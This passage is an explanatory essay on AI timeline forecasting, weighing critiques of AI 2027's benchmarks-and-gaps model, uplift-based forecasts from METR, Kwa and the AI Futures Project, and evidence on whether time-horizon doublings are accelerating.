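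Lifland and Kokotajlo gave up this part of the model with little resistance. In June they said that RE-Bench plausibly shouldn't be in the model at all and was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. In December they basically agreed that the step was pointless and said they had been short of time.

### Gap sizes that nobody can check

The AI Futures Project said that titotal's objection to the three-month doubling time in the engineering gap "might be true". Correcting the doubling time would move the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder less than a month earlier, so the objection matters mainly because it suggests that Lifland estimated the gap separately from the simulation that uses it.

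titotal's main complaint about the gaps is that they are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them. Saying that better numbers were outside a physicist's expertise, titotal offered none. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would like more validation too, but that it wasn't feasible in a model that included everything they considered highly relevant. The December reply adds that if they had left such factors out, they would have had to adjust the result by intuition anyway, and that it is more transparent to put a number on each one.

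This is a good reason to include the gaps, since leaving one out amounts to assuming that its size is zero, but it isn't evidence that the chosen sizes are right. The estimates are also hard to refute, because Lifland's 80% interval for the time needed to cross the feedback gap includes both one month and three and a half years.

Experts can badly misjudge such distances even for existing systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) compares the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks with the horizon on METR's suite. Its author had expected the first to be about 4 times as long as the second, but it now seemed to be around 20 times as long, and well over 100 times was plausible. Going from 4 to 20 takes 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if each takes four months. Like the feedback gap, this ratio depends on how much easy checking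 helps AI, though it isn't one of the seven gaps.

Zvi agrees that the gap sizes are "mostly a bunch of guessing" and would use them only to inform intuition, but he doubts that they cause a major disagreement in the main results. FutureSearch's forecast suggests that they do, because its larger gaps explain a good part of the three-year difference between its model's median date and Lifland's. The objection that the gap sizes have too little support puts more of the forecast in doubt than any other objection to this method.

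titotal also warned of overfitting. By titotal's count, the simpler method has nine parameters and the benchmarks-and-gaps method adds about five more, while METR's trend had only 11 data points. With so many adjustable numbers, a model can match past data and still predict badly. But the forecasters didn't choose the gap sizes to match METR's data, as Zvi's review points out about many of the model's parameters. The trouble with the gaps is that there are no data to fit them to.

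### What an unvalidated model is good for

The two sides also disagree about what a reader should do with such a forecast. titotal wants a model to have a strong conceptual justification or to match existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks this one meets neither condition. titotal accepts rough models as an exercise, but objects when people present them as rigorous research and others plan their lives around them. titotal proposes no alternative model, thinking that precise dates would only make people overconfident, and instead recommends plans that still work under extreme uncertainty.

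The AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school gives up a lot now for benefits over a whole career. They would be assuming that AI will change little during that career if they ignored it, or that it may change a great deal soon if they avoided all long commitments. The project thinks a weak model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict precisely how a war would go but still help the military prepare.

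Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" is poor guidance until someone puts numbers on it. It could mean that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, or that people should give at least a little weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies. These two readings lead to very different plans. His argument for stating probabilities is sound, but it doesn't show that seven gap estimates produce better probabilities than one overall guess.

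A reader of the June exchange suspected that the technical details mainly served to support what the forecasters already believed. If so, the simulation reflects their views but gives no independent reason to agree with them. Lifland conceded that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but said the modelling had changed their minds. Kokotajlo had moved his date to 2028 in significant part because of it, and Lifland's timelines had shortened and then lengthened.

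The December reply says that large errors are normal in this field. One of its examples is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of how AI could speed up its own development. Correcting some of that model's main inputs would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. The example may excuse the mistakes in AI 2027's model, but it also suggests that readers shouldn't put much trust in the median of any such model. Zvi thinks physics is the wrong standard for forecasting AI, but he agrees that even the least bad model available has to be good enough to be useful. He thinks AI 2027's model meets that standard.

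Publishing a model lets other people find its errors, which is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. titotal's reading of the code led to the discovery of the nine-month bug in how the simulation phases in AI's help with research. Nobody could have found a similar mistake in an unexplained guess. A published model also makes predictions that people can test along the way. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August revision, estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. This is some evidence about the scenario's overall pace, but the project was grading its own work, and the result doesn't show whether any particular gap was the right size.

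Lifland and Kokotajlo maintained in June that titotal's criticisms didn't overturn their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the criticisms wouldn't move their median much either, but later said the criticisms plausibly would. The claim about 2027 is easier to defend than the median because it needs only a substantial probability, and Lifland's revised models still gave roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027.

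In December the forecasters added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. Lifland had hesitated to add one because he worried that readers would dismiss the forecast as useless.

### What replaced the gap list

The model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025 has no RE-Bench step and no list of gaps. It resembles the simpler of the two older methods. The user sets a required time horizon and can add a single gap, measured in effective compute. This is closer to the approach of earlier models. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both estimated how much effective compute lies between automating 20% of research tasks and automating all of them.

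The change removed seven numbers that nobody could check, but the forecasters still had to allow for the difficulties those numbers represented. They now make most of that allowance in the required horizon, where critics can't dispute its parts separately.

titotal's complaint about complexity has less force against the new model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that the new model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. But METR also names two main uncertainties that remain. One is how to measure algorithmic progress. The other is how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate, which is much the same distance that the seven gaps were meant to measure.

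## The view that measured speed-up of real work is the better guide

Forecasters can also use uplift to estimate the remaining distance. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of the people whose job it may take over. If a laboratory's engineers get twice as much done with AI as they would without it, their uplift is 2. A forecaster then asks how fast uplift is rising and how high it will be when the laboratory no longer needs the engineers.

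This view is attractive because uplift is measured on real work. Uplift is lower when an AI system gets lost in a large codebase or misreads a vague request, because the system then saves its users less time. Difficulties that nobody has thought to list lower it too. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to estimate each gap separately, or guess what time horizon would make up for all of them.

Kokotajlo argued for this view in December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, although his own forecast still relied on the time horizon. He called coding uplift "a much better trend to extrapolate, if only we had the data". He thought that with a good study every six months for a few years, forecasters could predict when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* similarly argues that forecasting AI progress requires knowing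 how long people working with AI take to complete tasks, and that good data on this don't exist.

### Three meanings of uplift

People change what they work on once AI makes some tasks cheaper, so "twice as productive" can mean several things. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can now do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output has become, given that they can choose their tasks with AI in mind.
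- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI.

Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. If she still divides her day equally, she produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her old output would take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 1.33. Her new output would have taken twelve hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.5. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

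The gaps between the three measures widen as AI improves. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the uplift figures become 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, mainly that people choose their tasks sensibly, uplift in value always lies between the other two.

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, even though her project barely needs it. Her uplift on new tasks is very large, while her uplift in value is close to 1, meaning almost no gain. Forecasters want to know the uplift in value, but researchers can usually observe only the work people do now, so many measurements probably overstate it.

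### Kwa's simpler model

In a research note that METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a forecast around uplift. He disliked how strongly the AI Futures Model depends on the time horizon. Its predicted arrival date for the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one uncertain setting, whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Kwa's model leaves out the time horizon and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

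Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does these tasks so quickly that they never hold anything up, and that people can't make up for the remaining tasks by doing more of the automated ones. People then have only the share 1 − f left to do, so

uplift = 1 / (1 − f).

Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 2 if AI can do half of the tasks and 10 if it can do 90%.

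The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f = σ(v · (log E − log E₅₀)).

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises. On this curve f / (1 − f) equals (E / E₅₀)^v. Since f / (1 − f) is also uplift minus one, the two formulas combine into

uplift − 1 = (E / E₅₀)^v.

So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Uplift itself rises slowly at first and then faster, for example from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6.

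Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also assumed that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. With his range for v, uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months at first. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

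He chose conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work. But he called the parameter values educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours on the model and the write-up.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted that uplift would narrow the forecasts much, because so little evidence exists about its level or trend. Kwa replied with a calculation that took an uplift of 1.6 for early 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website and assumed at most 1.25 a year earlier. Uplift minus one would then have grown from 0.25 to 0.6 in a year. If it kept growing by the same factor each year, uplift would reach 20, or 95% automation, in about four years. He thought guesses like these were already evidence against the longest timelines.

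The developer then said that the website was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8. With that value, the same calculation gives 2.7 years instead of four, so changing one guess by 0.2 shortens the estimate by more than a year.

The 1.8 figure is also a parallel uplift, meaning that AI was worth having 1.8 times as many engineers. The AI Futures Model takes the square root to get serial uplift, which is only 1.34, equivalent to every engineer working 1.34 times as fast. Forecasters who agree on the facts can therefore quote different uplifts. Kwa and the developer did agree that uplift might plausibly become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

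### The three-parameter model

The AI Futures Project didn't wait that long. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple uplift model with three inputs: uplift today (U₀), uplift when the automated coder arrives (U_AC), and the time T in which uplift minus one doubles. The time remaining is

T × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028 if the count starts in August 2026. Kwa's model has the same growth pattern, so the two differ mainly in their numbers.

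The table changes one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 | Autumn 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at the automated coder milestone, but he expects the true value to be a little lower.

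The uplift method's main advantage is that its forecast depends little on the required uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland have used required time horizons of one year and 125 years, which are seven doublings apart. Even a large error in today's uplift is tolerable unless the true value is close to 1.

The doubling time is the weak point. The main evidence for it comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly out of respect for researchers who had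 the impression that uplift was rising more slowly.

The two surveys are also hard to compare. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean. The calculation is sensitive to the first figure because that figure is close to 1. If staff had reported 1.5 in September 2025, the raw doubling time would have been 2.7 months. The project accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has grown. That holds if people always inflate their gain by the same factor, but nobody has checked whether they do.

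The project also runs two other versions of its model, one that extrapolates the time horizon and one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three versions give similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. However, each forecaster chose the inputs for all three, and the project admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

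### What eight times as much code implies

In addition to the survey evidence on Anthropic, the company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note of July 2026, Kwa worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output.

Coding is only part of the job, so he used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

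Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β).

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, the uplift in total research output, Y, is M^β. Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI.

If coding takes half of working time and code output quadruples, total output only doubles (√4 = 2), because more code is worth less when the planning, writing and discussion that go with it haven't increased. By the same calculation, Anthropic's eightfold increase gives a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

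Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and he kept it fixed for simplicity. The uplift depends a good deal on this choice, since a β of 0.3 would give 1.9 and a β of 0.7 would give 4.3.

Kwa's estimate of total uplift depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. If code can't replace it easily, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, which leaves them many more hours for everything else. If code can replace it easily, they will have moved time towards coding, and coding about five times as fast is enough to produce that much. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range.

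He got 2.33 to 2.66 when he assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, and settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. That estimate assumes AI gives no help with the other half of the job.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first productivity experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift falls to about 2. His colleague Nate Rush thought that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for which the formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, but these discounts are modest, so 1.6 seems quite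 possible.

Forecasters can't put Kwa's estimate straight into the three-parameter model, which uses coding uplift. In his basic calculation, total uplift is 2.83 but the speed-up on coding alone is eightfold. Using 8 as today's uplift, with Kokotajlo's other values, would bring the automated coder forward by 14 months, to spring 2027. The threshold of 20 makes sense only if forecasters measure today's uplift the same way.

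Anthropic's figures also give a rough check on the doubling time. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots gives uplifts of 1.58, 2.41 and 2.83. Uplift minus one doubles every 2.3 months at the pace of the first interval and every eight months at the pace of the second. Kokotajlo's five months lies between them, but two quarters of growth can't establish a trend.

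### Experiments, surveys and merged code

Randomized experiments can measure speed-up without anyone having to interpret lines of code. METR ran the first one on experienced developers in early 2025. As eWeek's *Surprise* reports, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they regularly contributed to, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

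Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date because coding tools have improved greatly. The mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

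METR (2026) began a successor experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These results correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably higher than measured. Developers who ran several agents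 at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

Better AI makes this design harder to use, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving developers a fixed set of tasks. It could also randomize which developers may use AI at all, but then even more of the keenest users might refuse to take part.

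Surveys are easier to run. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their uplift from AI. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for the value of their work, depending on the wording. On one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

Uplift minus one doubles about every seven months as uplift rises from 1.3 to 2, but would take more than 20 months to double as it rises from 2 to 2.5. With Kokotajlo's other two values, the automated coder is about two and a half years away at the first rate and more than seven years away at the second. The workers may be poor forecasters, but their answers don't support a doubling time of five months.

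Respondents may also have overestimated their current uplift. METR's staff, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The highest estimates come from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 staff estimated their speed-up at as much as 12-fold in informal Slack votes. METR, which had spent weeks reviewing the company's internal data, considered these votes very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for individuals does not mean an equal speed-up for the company.

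Researchers can also estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this using transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift because they cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI.

Epoch AI used a similar method to study 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI. Epoch AI divided the median estimate among the days the contributor worked on the change, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

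In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained work estimated to take at least 24 hours without assistance. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101 because the repository was new. The increase is even steeper measured from the second half of 2025, when the share was about 1% across 1,000 contributor-days. The share then rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

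The estimated hours of work are less certain than their rise over time. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no measured human completion times to check them against. Epoch AI also treats the result as an upper bound, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently. Even in the latest quarter, about three quarters of contributor-days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. The study shows that exceptional days have become more common, but it doesn't give an average uplift that a forecaster could extrapolate.

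Together these measurements make it likely that uplift rose considerably between early 2025 and mid-2026. The present level is still uncertain by a factor of two or more, and the doubling time is even less certain.

### Whether the last tasks will fall

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave open whether AI could replace the whole coding staff, as an automated coder must. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the work and people do the other 5%. If AI can't do that last 5%, the laboratory still needs some of its coders, and uplift stops at 20.

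The two models handle this by assumption. In Kwa's model, AI approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses an S-curve that would level off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project defends a ceiling above 100% by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long AI will take to become able to do the last ones.

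Present data can't settle this, for the same reason that early RE-Bench scores couldn't reveal the benchmark's ceiling. Suppose the share f follows an S-curve with a ceiling of K, so that f / (K − f) doubles at regular intervals. Uplift rises from 1.25 to 2 when f goes from 20% to 50%. This takes 2.06 doublings if the ceiling is 95% and 1.95 if it is 105%, too small a difference for any survey or experiment to detect. Yet with the lower ceiling uplift never exceeds 20, while with the higher one AI takes over all the work about 4.5 doublings after f reaches 50%.

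A single uplift figure also doesn't show which tasks remain. Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, suggested that the limit might come from AI systems' judgement and alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) rather than their technical skill. Such weaknesses already hold uplift down, so the trend partly reflects them. But if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, Halstead expects that growth in uplift could slow as they become the main obstacle. To anticipate this slowdown, forecasters would need to know which tasks engineers still do themselves and why.

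## Does each doubling of task length come faster than the last?

Good data on uplift are scarce, so forecasters still rely heavily on the time horizon. To turn it into a date, they have to assume how it will grow. Two forecasters who agree on today's horizon, today's doubling time and the horizon an automated coder needs can still give dates years apart if one expects every doubling to take equally long and the other expects each to take less time than the one before.

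### Two formulas for growth

If the doubling time stays constant at T₀, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T₀),

where H₀ is the starting horizon. The time needed to reach a required horizon H is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, or T₀ × log₂(H/H₀).

AI 2027's forecasters also considered superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on, and the first n of them take

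T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a.

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings takes only T₀/a. The forecasters' write-up describes this rule in words, and *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* turns it into a formula for the horizon:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon rises as the bracket shrinks, and it becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/a. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 10%, so their horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. The formula can still be useful, because the simulation stops using it once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

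The table applies both formulas to several required horizons, before any speed-up from AI's help with research, which the forecasting models add separately.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doubling time is constant | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
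| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 125 work-years | 19.9 | 90 | 39 |
| 1,200 work-years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

Raising the requirement from one month to 1,200 years adds more than five years in the constant case but only 13 months in the accelerating case. In the accelerating case, the horizon takes 28 months to reach one month and 45 months to become infinite, so every longer requirement is met in the 17 months between. The horizon a job requires therefore makes little difference to the forecast of someone who is confident of acceleration.

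The rate of acceleration matters much more. Reaching tasks of ten work-years takes 73 months with no acceleration, 51 if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 37 at 10% and 28 at 15%. The April 2025 simulation drew the initial doubling time from a range, but it fixed the rate of acceleration at 10% in every accelerating run, as titotal pointed out. A graph on the AI 2027 website gave the rate as 15%. Lifland confirmed that the graph didn't come from the model. His later version of the model treats the rate as uncertain.

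### Does the starting horizon matter?

The date when the horizon becomes infinite, T₀/a, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. titotal considered this a sign that something was wrong. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

Lifland answers that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. He thinks doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so a less capable system should take longer to double its horizon. If the horizon in early 2025 had been one minute, it would have been 3.9 doublings further back on the same curve. The doubling time would then have been 6.8 months, and the horizon would have become infinite after 68 months instead of 45.

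This removes the absurd result, but the forecasters then need to know how hard doublings are at particular horizons, including very long ones that no AI system has reached.

### The argument from shared skills

Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. This roughly matches their formula. Each step is between five and six doublings, and if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the second step would take a little over half as long as the first.

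In December 2025, Lifland expanded on this idea, arguing that short tasks depend mainly on specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while very long tasks depend more on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A system uses these skills repeatedly on almost any long project, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

titotal is "extremely skeptical" that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. titotal also wanted the forecasters to find an actual measure of difficulty instead of relying on intuition.

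Nguyen and Fithian have since provided such a measure for METR's tasks. Above the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, a doubling doesn't seem to get easier as tasks get longer, at least within the range METR can test. This counts against a formula in which doublings speed up steadily from 15 minutes onwards.

It counts less against Lifland's own view, because his intuition is that strong acceleration begins at task lengths between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found that the formula had too much acceleration at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple, and lowered his median for the rate from 10% to 8%.

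The forecast depends heavily on when acceleration starts. Suppose the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one work-week (40 hours), and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches ten work-years after about 60 months, compared with 37 if acceleration starts at once and 73 if it never starts. It reaches one work-month after almost 42 months, nearly the same as with a constant doubling time. So a forecaster could accept the argument from shared skills and still expect steady doublings for the next few years.

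### The argument from infinite horizons

METR measures task length in human time, so an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length might have an infinite horizon, because no task that people can do would be too long for it. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, growth in the horizon has to become superexponential at some point, because a constant number of doublings for each tenfold increase in effective compute would leave the horizon finite at that amount.

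In April 2025 the forecasters themselves weren't sure that this argument works under METR's definition. METR measures the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, not whether the system beats people. If even an excellent system fails more often as tasks get longer, its success rate could eventually fall below the chosen threshold. titotal adds that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that would take a person infinite time.

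Lifland later tried to answer the point about success rates by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which exceeds 80% as long as p is at least 1.6%. The coders also have to be able to tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy when a program scores the work, but hard on a vague project with no tests, which is the kind of work that AI systems would be taking over.

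The argument makes it plausible that horizon growth eventually speeds up, but doesn't show when. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near infinite horizons, but he thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely and expects the acceleration to appear earlier. A forecast of the automated coder depends on whether the acceleration appears before the horizon reaches the required length, and the argument doesn't settle that.

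The AI Futures Project nevertheless concluded in December that the 45% weight Lifland's original forecast gave superexponential growth was too low. It relied on these conceptual arguments and agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up in the data was only weak evidence.

### METR's trend

When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The periods overlap, so the estimates aren't independent, but they suggest that growth was faster in 2024 and 2025 than before.

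In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the full cut applied to the newest model and none of it to the models of early 2024, the doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to about 93. Most of the speed-up therefore remains after the correction.

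Later estimates are closer to four months. Kokotajlo adopted that figure in April 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives the same one. If doublings were getting steadily faster, later estimates should be shorter than 89 days, though differences in method could hide a speed-up.

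The speed-up since 2024 has at least three possible explanations. Each doubling may take less time than the last, as AI 2027's accelerating case assumes. Growth may instead have switched once to a faster but constant rate. Or the recent pace may be temporary. METR raised this last possibility in its original paper, because companies had just begun to train models heavily for agentic work and may have made the easiest gains first.

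*METR Time Horizons* makes a more specific case for a temporary speed-up. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, against about threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Spending on reinforcement learning started from a low base, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. If it used 1% of a company's compute and grew tenfold a year while the total stayed the same, it would use all of the compute within two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

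Shorter delays between training and release can also make progress look like it is accelerating. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this favoured superexponential growth. titotal showed that it counts against superexponential growth. Suppose two models come out 24 months apart, the first seven months after training and the second one month after. The company finished training them 30 months apart, so the same progress took longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

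### Can the data distinguish the curves?

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data from early 2025. One was AI 2027's formula with better-fitting values, a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a doubling time of 4.6 months and a rate of 8.4%. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also had three adjustable values. The two fitted the past almost equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. A few months is long enough for Jurkovic's superhuman coder but far short of Lifland's ten years. The AI Futures Project agreed with titotal on this point.

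METR's comparison of curves doesn't settle whether doublings are getting faster either. It found that an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is AI 2027's formula with a = 50%. The hyperbola's worse fit is little evidence against a = 10%, which gives a curve much closer to an exponential.

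AI 2027's numbers can be checked directly against the horizons that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied from METR's data file in October 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about eleven and a half months later, when the constant formula predicts a horizon of about 88 minutes and the accelerating formula about 105. METR estimated its 80% horizon at 70 minutes, with a 95% interval from 27 to 170. The central estimate is below both predictions, but both are well inside the interval.

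The result also depends on which horizon a forecaster follows. Over the same period, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling about every three months, while the 80% horizon doubled about every five months. AI 2027's threshold uses the 80% horizon, so its forecast depends on the slower and less well-known trend.

The estimates for the newest models are especially noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier, but that the interval for Opus 4.6's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

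In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought that forecast was much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Her revision is good evidence that progress beat the long-run trend, but a faster constant rate and an accelerating one would explain it equally well.

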